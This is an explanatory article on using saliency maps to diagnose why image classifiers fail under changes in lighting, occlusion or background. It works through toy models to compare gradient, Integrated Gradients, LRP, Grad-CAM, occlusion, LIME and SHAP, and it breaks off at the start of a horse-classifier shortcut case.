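# Using saliency maps to diagnose why image classifiers fail when lighting, occlusion or background change

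## What does it mean to say that a classifier relies on the background?

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a coloured overlay on a photograph that gives each pixel or region a score, meant to measure how much it contributed to one output of an image classifier. Engineers often draw these maps when a classifier that did well in tests starts to make mistakes, for example when the light changes, the picture blurs or a branch hangs in front of the object. They want to know which part of the picture led to the output. If the colour lies on the hedge behind a road sign and not on the sign, an engineer is likely to conclude that the classifier relies on the background and that this is why it failed. Both conclusions may be right, but neither follows from the map alone. Understanding why requires knowing what a classifier computes and what "relies on" means.

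### What training rewards

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, called a class score, for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the predicted class. Most classifiers rescale their scores to positive numbers that sum to one, so the output for a photograph of a road sign might be 0.55 for "wildlife crossing", 0.40 for "children" and 0.05 shared among the other classes. Scores can change considerably without changing the predicted class.

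Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets the weights with the help of labelled images. For each image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, the network computes p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the rescaled score of the correct class, and the training program changes the weights so as to lower the average loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

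This formula contains images and labels, but no information about which pixels belong to the sign. A feature that raises the score of the correct class therefore lowers the loss, whether it is on the sign or in the background.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the consequence with birds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in them, and most photographs of landbirds have land. A network trained to tell the two groups apart can get most of the training images right from the water alone, but it then fails on a landbird in front of a lake. According to the survey, training may favour the background because it is easier to learn or because the bird's features are noisier. The second reason probably applies to road signs as well. If the symbol on the sign is dim or smeared in many training photographs while the trees behind it remain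 recognisable, the trees are the more reliable clue in that data.

A classifier can do well on test images without recognising objects by their shape. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to chance when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Testing on images of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network used. Similarly, the paper notes that if most cows in the training set stand on grass, a classifier can find cows by detecting grass, but this fails when a cow is on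 a beach.

### Environmental variation and distribution shift

Environmental variation is any change in the conditions of a picture that leaves the correct label unchanged. The most familiar kind is lighting, as when the same traffic sign is photographed at noon and at dusk. Weather can put fog or falling snow between the camera and the sign, and a car that moves during the exposure can blur the image. Occlusion means that something covers part of the object, such as a branch across one corner of the sign. The background varies when the same type of sign stands in front of a hedge on one road and a shop window on another. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) lists nearly the same obstacles to sign recognition and adds faded colour.

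Researchers can also create these conditions in synthetic images. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher et al., 2025) presents a dataset of 105,500 rendered images of 211 types of German road sign. The scenes use 327 environments, which also provide the lighting, and three quarters of the scenes include a tree that may cast a shadow on the sign. The images also simulate exposure errors, lens flare, noise, motion blur, dirt and wear. The dataset records the settings for every image, so an engineer can check how much blur was applied to an image that a classifier misread.

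Dusk, fog, blur and a branch all obscure the sign, while a new background changes only what surrounds it. Real photographs usually combine the two kinds of change (dusk darkens the hedge along with the sign), which is a large part of why real errors are hard to explain.

Distribution shift means that the images a classifier receives in use differ systematically from those in its training set. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports an example from radar images. Using only the ground around the vehicle, with the vehicle itself removed, a network identified the right vehicle in 75.6% of images from the scenes used in training, but in only 6.9% of images from new scenes. The ground was correlated with particular vehicles in the training scenes but was almost no help in identifying vehicles in the new ones.

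### Shortcut or legitimate context?

The radar clutter is a clear example of a shortcut (or spurious cue), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about and may fail elsewhere. Road signs are harder to classify this way because their surroundings can be related to their meaning. Signs that warn of deer, for example, stand mostly in the countryside, where deer cross roads. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) sorted 82 types of German road sign by the surroundings that the traffic code makes most likely. They assigned wildlife crossing signs to nature, signs warning of children to towns, and some signs to both.

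Whether the countryside is a shortcut for the deer sign depends on the task. Under the strict criterion in *Navigating Shortcuts*, a feature is spurious if it correlates with the label but is not relevant to the task, even if the correlation holds in the world at large and not just in the collected pictures. The countryside is therefore spurious if the task is to read the sign, but relevant if the task is to guess which sign is likely at this spot. Someone has to decide which task it is, because the training data does not determine it.

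In practice, one may want a classifier to use both the object and its background. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, give the example of drivers in fog, who rely on the road layout and the vehicles around them when they can see little else. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, also note that a classifier may need the background when the object is blurry or distorted. If a triangular warning sign is only half legible at dusk, trees around it are decent evidence that it warns of deer. Relying on the trees becomes a problem when they outweigh a perfectly legible symbol, or when the classifier is used in a country that places its signs by different rules. "Context" is therefore best used as a neutral word for the object's surroundings, whether or not they carry legitimate information about its class. Calling the use of context a shortcut requires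 a further argument about the task.

### Three claims about one misread sign

Suppose a car passes a sign that warns of children, at the edge of a village. It is dusk and there is a row of trees behind the sign. The classifier returns the scores given earlier, 0.55 for "wildlife crossing" and 0.40 for "children", and so gets the sign wrong. An engineer computes a saliency map for the "wildlife crossing" score and finds most of the weight on the trees. She writes in the error log that the classifier relied on the background. Her note runs together three claims:

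1. **Map claim:** the saliency map puts weight on the background.
2. **Reliance claim:** the classifier relies on the background. That is, changing the background, with the rest of the picture held fixed, changes the output.
3. **Cause claim:** this reliance caused the error. With the same sign in the same light and no trees to suggest deer, the classifier would have given the right answer.

She can check the map claim by looking at the map. The other two claims are about what would happen if the photograph were different, so to check them she needs an intervention, which is a controlled change to the image. We can write the photograph as a pair (o, b), for object and background, and the classifier's scores as f(o, b). The reliance claim is that f(o, b′) differs from f(o, b) for some other background b′. The cause claim is stronger, because it requires the predicted class to be wrong for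 (o, b) and right for (o, b′), where b′ is a background that does not favour the wrong class.

Suppose she now replaces the trees with a row of equally dim houses, then with a wall, a field and a car park, and the scores stay at 0.55 and 0.40 each time. The map does put weight on the trees, but as far as anyone can tell, the classifier doesn't rely on them. The weight came from the way the method computes its map.

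Suppose instead that replacing the trees with houses changes the scores to 0.49 for "wildlife crossing" and 0.46 for "children". The classifier does rely on the background, but it still answers "wildlife crossing". She then puts the trees back and brightens only the sign, and "children" gets the higher score. The reliance claim is true, but the cause claim is false, because the poor light on the sign produced the error and a background of houses would not have prevented it.

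She has grounds for saying the background caused the error only if the houses change the classifier's answer to "children." Even then, brightening the sign alone might also have corrected the answer. In that case, the trees and the dusk produced the error together, and "the background caused it" is true but leaves out the dusk.

The cause claim implies the reliance claim, because if the predicted class changes with the background, so does the output. The map claim has no such link to the other two, and it can also be false while the reliance claim is true. Adhikari and colleagues open their paper with a photograph of a sofa for which ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave predictions such as "lakeside" and "coast". The map for the top prediction highlighted the sofa. This is one picture, and the evidence that the surroundings drove the output is the predicted class itself, but an engineer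 who trusted the map would have looked for the fault in the sofa rather than its surroundings.

### How often reliance leads to errors

A classifier that relies on the background may make few errors until the background changes. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect on thousands of images by cutting objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled images, and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Because pasting leaves rough edges that can themselves cause errors, they compared two pasted sets, one with new backgrounds from the object's own class and one with backgrounds from random classes. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the random backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the experiment's nine broad classes.

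Xiao and colleagues then went through the images one at a time. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified about 35% of the images correctly in the original but incorrectly once the object was placed on a random background. The original background spoilt an otherwise correct answer in only a few images. So on ordinary test photographs, the network often relied on the background but rarely made errors because of it. The 35% figure probably overstates how often the network needed the original background, since a random background can also mislead it, and the edges left by cutting out the object may cause some of the errors. The reliance can still cause errors on other backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made a network predict the background's class.

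Newer networks also depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models of several designs. Accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points when objects were on a plain background. With the object painted out, six representative models still picked the right class, out of about a thousand, for 13.3% of the pictures on average. When the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from less and less related classes, accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar pairings. A minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, had the opposite effect.

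The same study gives a reason to be careful with the word "cause". In one type of network, the vision transformer, researchers can read off a provisional class for each small patch of the image. Bersch and colleagues found errors in which many patches gave the correct class but the final prediction was wrong. In the model they studied most closely, the correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A mismatched background may have triggered such an error, but the network had detected the object and seems to have combined the evidence badly. The researchers say they have not established the mechanism.

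How much a classifier relies on the background also depends on how it computes its scores. A diffusion classifier uses an image-generating model and picks the class whose description allows the best reconstruction of the picture. The reconstruction error is summed over all pixels, so a large background strongly affects the choice whatever the object is. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), such a classifier reached 81.30% accuracy on images with the background removed, lower than on the unaltered images. A conventional classifier, tested for comparison, reached 97.14%, about the same as with the background in place.

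Relying on the background does more harm under distribution shift. In the radar study, removing the background raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors there. But the network still misclassified about seven in ten vehicles without it, so the background accounted for only a small part of the failure.

### The common inference

Even so, researchers often judge a classifier directly from its saliency maps. In their study of sign backgrounds, Sielemann and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to add up the weight inside an object mask, a labelled outline of the pixels that belong to the object. High weight on the object is treated as evidence of a healthy classifier, and high weight on the background as evidence that the classifier relies on spurious correlations.

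The procedure is attractive because it needs only a map and a mask, and for the waterbirds it would give the right verdict if the map was accurate. But anyone using it infers reliance from the map without an intervention, and infers a fault from reliance without checking whether the context was legitimate. According to Sielemann and colleagues, nobody had yet evaluated the assumption systematically. To test it, they rendered six sets of road-sign images that differ only in how much the camera angle varies and in whether the background correlates with the sign class.

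## How do saliency methods compute their maps?

A saliency map that puts weight on the trees may or may not be evidence that the classifier relies on them, depending on how the method computed that weight. Engineers choose among half a dozen common methods, and two of these can give quite different maps of the same photograph even when both are implemented correctly.

Two toy models, small enough to work out by hand, illustrate how saliency methods work. Each has two inputs: object evidence o, meaning how clearly the sign's symbol shows, and background evidence b, meaning how strongly the surroundings suggest the class. Both equal 1 in the example photograph. The additive model computes the score 2o + b, which is 3 here. The either-cue model computes min(1, o + b), the smaller of 1 and o + b. Its score is 1 here, and would still be 1 if one of the inputs were 0. Several methods also need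 a baseline, a value that stands for a missing input. The baseline is 0 in both toy models and often black in photographs.

### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a saliency map. They started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so that the size of the weight gives the importance of the pixel. A deep network is not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

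Mᵢ = |∂S_c(x) / ∂xᵢ|, taken at x = x₀

S_c is the raw score of class c, before the network rescales its scores to sum to one. The program computes derivatives as it does in training, but it holds the network's weights fixed and differentiates S_c with respect to the pixels. This takes one forward pass, which computes the scores, and one backward pass. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes, which gives one number for every pixel.

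In the additive model, raising o by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and raising b by 0.01 raises it by 0.01, so the gradient is 2 for the object and 1 for the background. In the either-cue model, o + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A tiny change to either input doesn't change the score, so both gradients are 0, an effect known as saturation.

Gradient maps of real photographs look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative itself is erratic. They moved in small steps from one photograph to a copy that no person could tell apart from it, and the derivative for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the maps:

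M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + noiseₖ)

SmoothGrad worked best with noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. Beyond about 50 copies the maps hardly changed, so the method needs about 50 gradients. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because nobody knew the correct map for these images. One of their criteria was that the highlights should fall on the object and not the background, but a perfectly faithful map of a classifier that relies on the background would not meet it. SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation. With noise of 0.2 on each input of the either-cue model, o + b falls below 1 in about one copy in 5,000, so the average gradient is still only 0.0002.

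The sign of the gradient is also a difficulty because it can depend on how an object contrasts with its background. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. They got clearer maps for ImageNet photographs by dropping the sign, but a map without it doesn't show whether trees raised or lowered the score for "wildlife crossing".

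The gradient × input method multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the slope of the score with respect to that pixel, and the product is the pixel's contribution to the score. Any pixel whose value is 0 also gets 0 in the map, so if 0 encodes black, the map omits a black ball on a white background even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

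Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0, and the method discards any negative gradient at these units. This makes the maps sharper, but *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) notes that it can also prevent the method from highlighting inputs that lower the score.

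### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by looking at more than one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, fades the picture in from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x, computes the gradient at every stage, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

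The number α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In the additive model, the gradients are 2 and 1 at every stage, so the attributions are 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1. In the either-cue model, both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. The gradient for each input is 1 until the sum reaches the cap at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. Each input therefore gets an attribution of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

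The two halves add up to 1, which is the photograph's score minus the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to this difference, a property they call completeness. An engineer can use it to check the calculation, because a program can only approximate the integral. In their experience, 20 to 300 gradients bring the sum to within 5% of the difference. Like the plain gradient map, this map has one value per pixel.

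Each of these values is relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, since it contains no object and the network gives it a score near zero. A score near zero is not enough, because an imperceptible change to a photograph can stop the network from detecting the class. If the altered photograph were the baseline, traces of it would appear in the map.

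A black baseline has its own drawback because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). A pixel that is black in the photograph matches the baseline, so its attribution is exactly 0. The symbols on German warning signs are black, so on a sign showing running children, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can put weight on the white field around the children but hardly any on the children themselves, however much the classifier depends on them. Dusk brings the rest of the picture closer to black, which shrinks the factor there too.

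An engineer can choose another baseline, such as grey or noise, or average over many baselines, but none of these choices is neutral. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes one averaging method, Expected Gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For the misread sign, the natural baseline would be the same scene with other surroundings, and a black image is a poor substitute.

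Integrated Gradients is justified more by axioms than by experiments. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could separate a faulty map from a faulty classifier, so they listed properties that a good method should have and argued that theirs was the only one of its kind to satisfy them all. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. These proofs show that the method assigns values consistently, but they do not establish that replacing a region with a high value would change the classifier's output.

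### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give this version of the rule:

rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼθⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ aᵢθᵢₖ)] · rₖ

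The relevance of unit j is rⱼ, its output in the forward pass is aⱼ, and θⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k in the next layer. The small number ε absorbs some of the relevance where contributions are weak or cancel out. Otherwise, each layer passes on all the relevance it received. The map has one value per pixel and takes about as much computation as a gradient, but someone has to supply a rule for every type of layer in the network.

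In the additive model the object contributes 2 of the 3 points and the background 1, so LRP hands back 2 and 1. The either-cue model has no single answer, because a network can compute min(1, o + b) in more than one way:

- **As 1 − ReLU(1 − o − b).** The ReLU unit receives −1 and puts out 0. It contributed nothing to the score, so it gets no relevance to hand back, and the map is 0 and 0.
- **As ReLU(o + b) − ReLU(o + b − 1).** The two units put out 2 and 1, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The first unit gets relevance 2, which it splits into 1 and 1. The second gets −1, which it splits into −0.5 and −0.5. The map is 0.5 and 0.5.

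Both networks give the same output for every input, but their maps differ. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for this reason, arguing that attributions should not depend on how a network implements a function. The maps also depend on the details of the LRP rule. If the constant −1 inside the second unit counts as an input with its own share, the second network also yields 0 and 0. This is the result of gradient × input, which Shrikumar and colleagues say is equivalent to the original LRP rules up to scaling.

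Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that passes back differences from a baseline. Their example of saturation is in effect the either-cue model, built in the first of the two ways. Between baseline and photograph, the ReLU unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is 0.5. Each cue causes half of the fall, so DeepLIFT gives it 0.5. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that it too can give different maps for equivalent networks.

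### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images for many years, process a picture into stacks of feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers that records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. The late layers respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects and still keep a rough record of position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore computed their map at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The program first averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aₖ, which has Z cells, to find out how much that map matters for the class:

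αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass to compute its map. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, this map is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the overlay's smooth outlines come from the enlargement.

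If one feature map responds to the sign and another to the trees, Grad-CAM can reproduce the additive model's ratio of 2 to 1. In the either-cue model the gradients are 0, so the weights αₖ are also 0 and the map is blank. A variant called Score-CAM computes the weights without gradients. It masks the photograph with each feature map and uses the class score of the masked photograph as that feature map's weight, which requires one forward pass per feature map.

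### Covering part of the picture

An engineer who cannot see inside the network can still cover part of the picture and look at the scores. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs for this purpose, and their question was whether the network had identified the object or just used its surroundings. The value for a region R is the drop in the score:

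A(R) = S_c(x) − S_c(x with R covered)

In the additive model, covering the sign lowers the score from 3 to 1, a drop of 2, and covering the trees lowers it from 3 to 2, a drop of 1. In the either-cue model, the score stays at 1 whether the sign is covered, min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, or the trees are, min(1, 1 + 0) = 1. Both drops are therefore 0, although covering the sign and trees together would lower the score to 0.

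Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the predicted class for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the network predicted "Pomeranian" for most positions, but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, lettering produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, yet the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A feature can evidently be very active without having much effect on the prediction, which is why Grad-CAM weights its feature maps by the gradient.

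The size of the square sets the resolution, and every position requires a forward pass. A square of 32 pixels that moves across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 has 25 × 25 = 625 positions. Smaller squares are slower and can miss features the network relies on. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, describes a network that tells cats from dogs by a watermark in the corner of the cat pictures. Covering the boxes of a coarse grid one at a time made the corner stand out in the map, but a finer grid did not, because the method never covers several boxes at once.

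Occlusion comes closest of all the methods to testing whether the classifier relies on the trees, because it changes the image and measures the output. But it compares the trees with a grey square, which is not a background that occurs on any road.

### LIME, Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Covering several regions at once creates a new problem, which is how to divide the effect among them. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier, does it by regression:

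1. The program divides the photograph into M regions, usually patches of similar colour.
2. It makes many copies with a random selection of regions replaced by a baseline. A list z of ones and zeros records which regions are still visible in each copy.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy.
4. It fits a linear formula to the scores by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (S_c(x_z) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ)²

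The fitted weight wⱼ is region j's value in the map. The function π(z) gives copies that resemble the original image more influence on the fit, and a penalty keeps the number of non-zero weights small. LIME requires only the classifier's outputs. Its maps can't show detail finer than the regions, and it needs one forward pass per copy, typically hundreds or thousands in total. Because LIME draws the copies at random, two runs can give different maps. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME.

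For the additive model, any choice of π gives 2 and 1, since the model is already linear. For the either-cue model, there are four possible copies, which score 1 if at least one cue is visible and 0 if neither is. If we leave out the penalty and multiply a copy's influence by a factor q for each hidden region, the fit gives each cue a weight of q/(1 + q). With q = 1, all copies count equally and the map is 0.5 and 0.5. With q = 0.25 it is 0.2 and 0.2, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the 0 and 0 that occlusion gives. The weight given to the trees therefore depends on a setting that few users ever look at.

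Shapley values remove this freedom by defining a fair share. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let v(T) be the score when only the regions in the set T are visible. Add the regions to an empty picture one after another, and credit each with the change in score at the moment it appears. The Shapley value of a region is its average credit over all possible orders:

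φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M!] · [v(T with j) − v(T)]

The sum runs over all sets T that do not contain j. With two cues, there are two orders. In the additive model, the sign adds 2 and the trees add 1 in either order. In the either-cue model, whichever cue comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each cue's average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

The trouble is the cost. As *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes, an exact computation needs all 2ᴹ combinations of regions, which for 20 regions is more than a million forward passes. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee found a shortcut, Kernel SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if a copy with k visible regions has the influence

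π(z) ∝ (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of M. With ten regions, a copy that shows one region or nine counts 70 times as much as a copy that shows five. For k = 0 and k = M the formula divides by zero, which means that the fit must be exact there, so the values add up to the score of the photograph minus that of the baseline. In practice the program samples combinations, and it reaches a given accuracy with fewer forward passes than it would by sampling orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that LIME's usual weighting divides non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

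### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens through a mechanism called self-attention. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP work on it without change because they use only its outputs. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also work because a transformer provides the differentiable score they need. LRP requires additional rules for the attention layers, and Grad-CAM requires a grid of positions to replace the convolutional feature maps.

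*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) applies Grad-CAM to CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar lists of numbers. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the user writes a text prompt for each class, and the similarity between image and prompt replaces the class score. For each prompt, the researchers computed this similarity in a forward pass and took its gradient with respect to the activations of a late layer in the image network. They then averaged the gradient over all positions and combined the activations using these averages as weights, as in the original Grad-CAM. Their version of CLIP divides images of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so the map has 16 × 16 cells.

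The researchers tried this on a few pictures. In a picture of coloured shapes, the map for "a green circle" highlighted the green circle. The map for "a green square" split its weight between a red square and the green circle, although the picture contained no green square. The researchers conclude that CLIP does not reliably link colour to shape. The result also shows that a map can have weight even when its class is absent from the picture. They caution that after many layers of self-attention, a token may hold information from outside its own position in the picture.

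Attention weights record how much each token draws on the others. Sundararajan and colleagues argued against using them as a saliency map in an older type of language network, because information also reaches the output by other routes. The objection also holds for vision transformers, whose tokens carry information past the attention step. The provisional classes that Bersch and colleagues read off patch by patch cannot replace a saliency map either, because the class a patch suggests is not the same as its contribution to the answer.

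### Why the methods disagree

All the methods give the same result for the additive model, but their results differ for the either-cue model, where, unlike in the additive model, the effect of the trees depends on the sign.

| Method | What the value of a region measures | Access needed | 2o + b | min(1, o + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | Change in score for a tiny change to the region | Inside of network | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 (SmoothGrad: nearly 0) |
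| Grad-CAM | Presence of late-layer features that would raise the score if slightly stronger | Inside of network | Ratio 2 to 1 | Blank |
| LRP | Share of the score, passed back through the layers | Inside of network | 2 and 1 | Depends on how the network is built |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the rise in score as the whole picture fades in | Inside of network | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion | Drop in score if this region alone disappears | Outputs only | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
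| LIME | Slope of a linear fit to partly hidden copies | Outputs only | 2 and 1 | Between 0 and 0.5 each |
| Kernel SHAP | Average effect of adding the region, over all orders | Outputs only | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The methods give different results for the either-cue model because they measure different things, and none of the results is a mistake. Occlusion measures how much the score falls when a cue is removed. The score doesn't fall without the trees, so occlusion correctly gives them 0. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values divide the score of 1 between the two cues. Either cue could have produced that score alone, so the obvious split is half each, which is what both methods give.

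An engineer who confuses the questions will draw the wrong conclusion. Under the earlier definition of reliance, the either-cue model does not rely on the background in this photograph, because changing only the background cannot alter its output while the sign is fully visible. An Integrated Gradients map would still assign half of its weight to the background. The gradient map can also mislead, because its two zeros would also fit a model that ignores both cues.

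Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score of min(x₁, x₂), which needs both cues, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients increases both inputs in proportion from the baseline. x₁ is always the smaller input, so only x₁ affects the score, and it gets an attribution of 1 while x₂ gets 0. Shapley values add the cues one at a time and average over both orders. The first cue adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each gets 0.5. The researchers call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

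The same kind of disagreement occurs in real networks. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several methods with occlusion on 2,510 photographs, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two maps rank the regions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, which they took as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It may be, but its ranking of the regions is still only loosely related to the drops in score that occlusion measures.

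### Which class the map is for

S_c appears in every formula above, so every map is for one class, which the user has to choose. Most software picks the predicted class by default. For the sign at the edge of the village, that gives a map of what supported "wildlife crossing". A map for "children" would show what supported the right answer. Someone who wants to explain the error probably wants to know why "wildlife crossing" scored higher than "children", and neither map shows that directly.

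Suppose that the raw scores for the two classes are simple sums, with o = b = 1 as before:

- "wildlife crossing": 2o + 2b = 4
- "children": 3o + 0.5b = 3.5

The map for "wildlife crossing" assigns 2 to both the sign and the trees, which suggests that they mattered equally. The map for "children" assigns 3 to the sign and only 0.5 to the trees. "Wildlife crossing" leads by the difference between the scores, −o + 1.5b = 0.5, and the map of this difference is −1 for the sign and +1.5 for the trees. The sign added more to the score for "children", so the trees alone put the wrong class ahead. If b were 0, "children" would win by 3 to 2. Neither single-class map shows this by itself.

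Researchers have used such comparisons for some time. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a network's errors on ImageNet by mapping both the correct and the predicted class, and found that some errors came from images that fit more than one label. Smilkov and colleagues subtracted the map for one class from the map for another. They first scaled both maps to the same range, which makes the picture clearer but means the values no longer add up to one class's lead over the other. Nielsen and colleagues mention extensions of Grad-CAM that map why a network predicted one class rather than another.

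The choice between the raw score and the rescaled score is part of the same decision. A class can gain in rescaled score because its own raw score rises or because the others fall. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores for this reason when they generated pictures typical of a class. The gradient of the rescaled score p_c makes the dependence explicit:

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · (∂S_c/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂Sⱼ/∂xᵢ)

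The softmax probability p_c depends on the raw scores of every class, so a map of it already compares class c with all the alternatives. But the probability saturates when the model is confident. With two classes and p_c = 0.999, its gradient is the difference between the two raw-score gradients multiplied by 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so the map nearly vanishes. CLIP users also choose between mapping the similarity for one prompt and mapping a probability over a list of prompts, which changes with the list.

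Not every method responds to the choice of class. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for different classes, so comparing its maps for "wildlife crossing" and "children" would be uninformative. Grad-CAM does respond, but its map doesn't show how close a class came to being predicted. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network was more than 99.99% sure it showed an airliner, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. They present this as a sign of robustness, but for someone diagnosing an error, it means that a map for the true class can lie exactly on the object even when the classifier gives that class almost no probability.

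## When have saliency maps exposed a real shortcut?

Saliency maps have several times helped researchers find a shortcut that ordinary test scores had not revealed. The map led them to suspect a particular part of the picture, but they needed an edited image or a new set of images to confirm it.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a widely used set of photographs in 20 classes. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures small patterns of edges, summarises them for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and adds up weighted evidence for each class. The second was a deep network that had first been trained on ImageNet. The researchers measured average precision, which is 100% if a classifier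 ranks every picture of a class above all the others. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%, a difference too small to suggest that they recognised horses in different ways.

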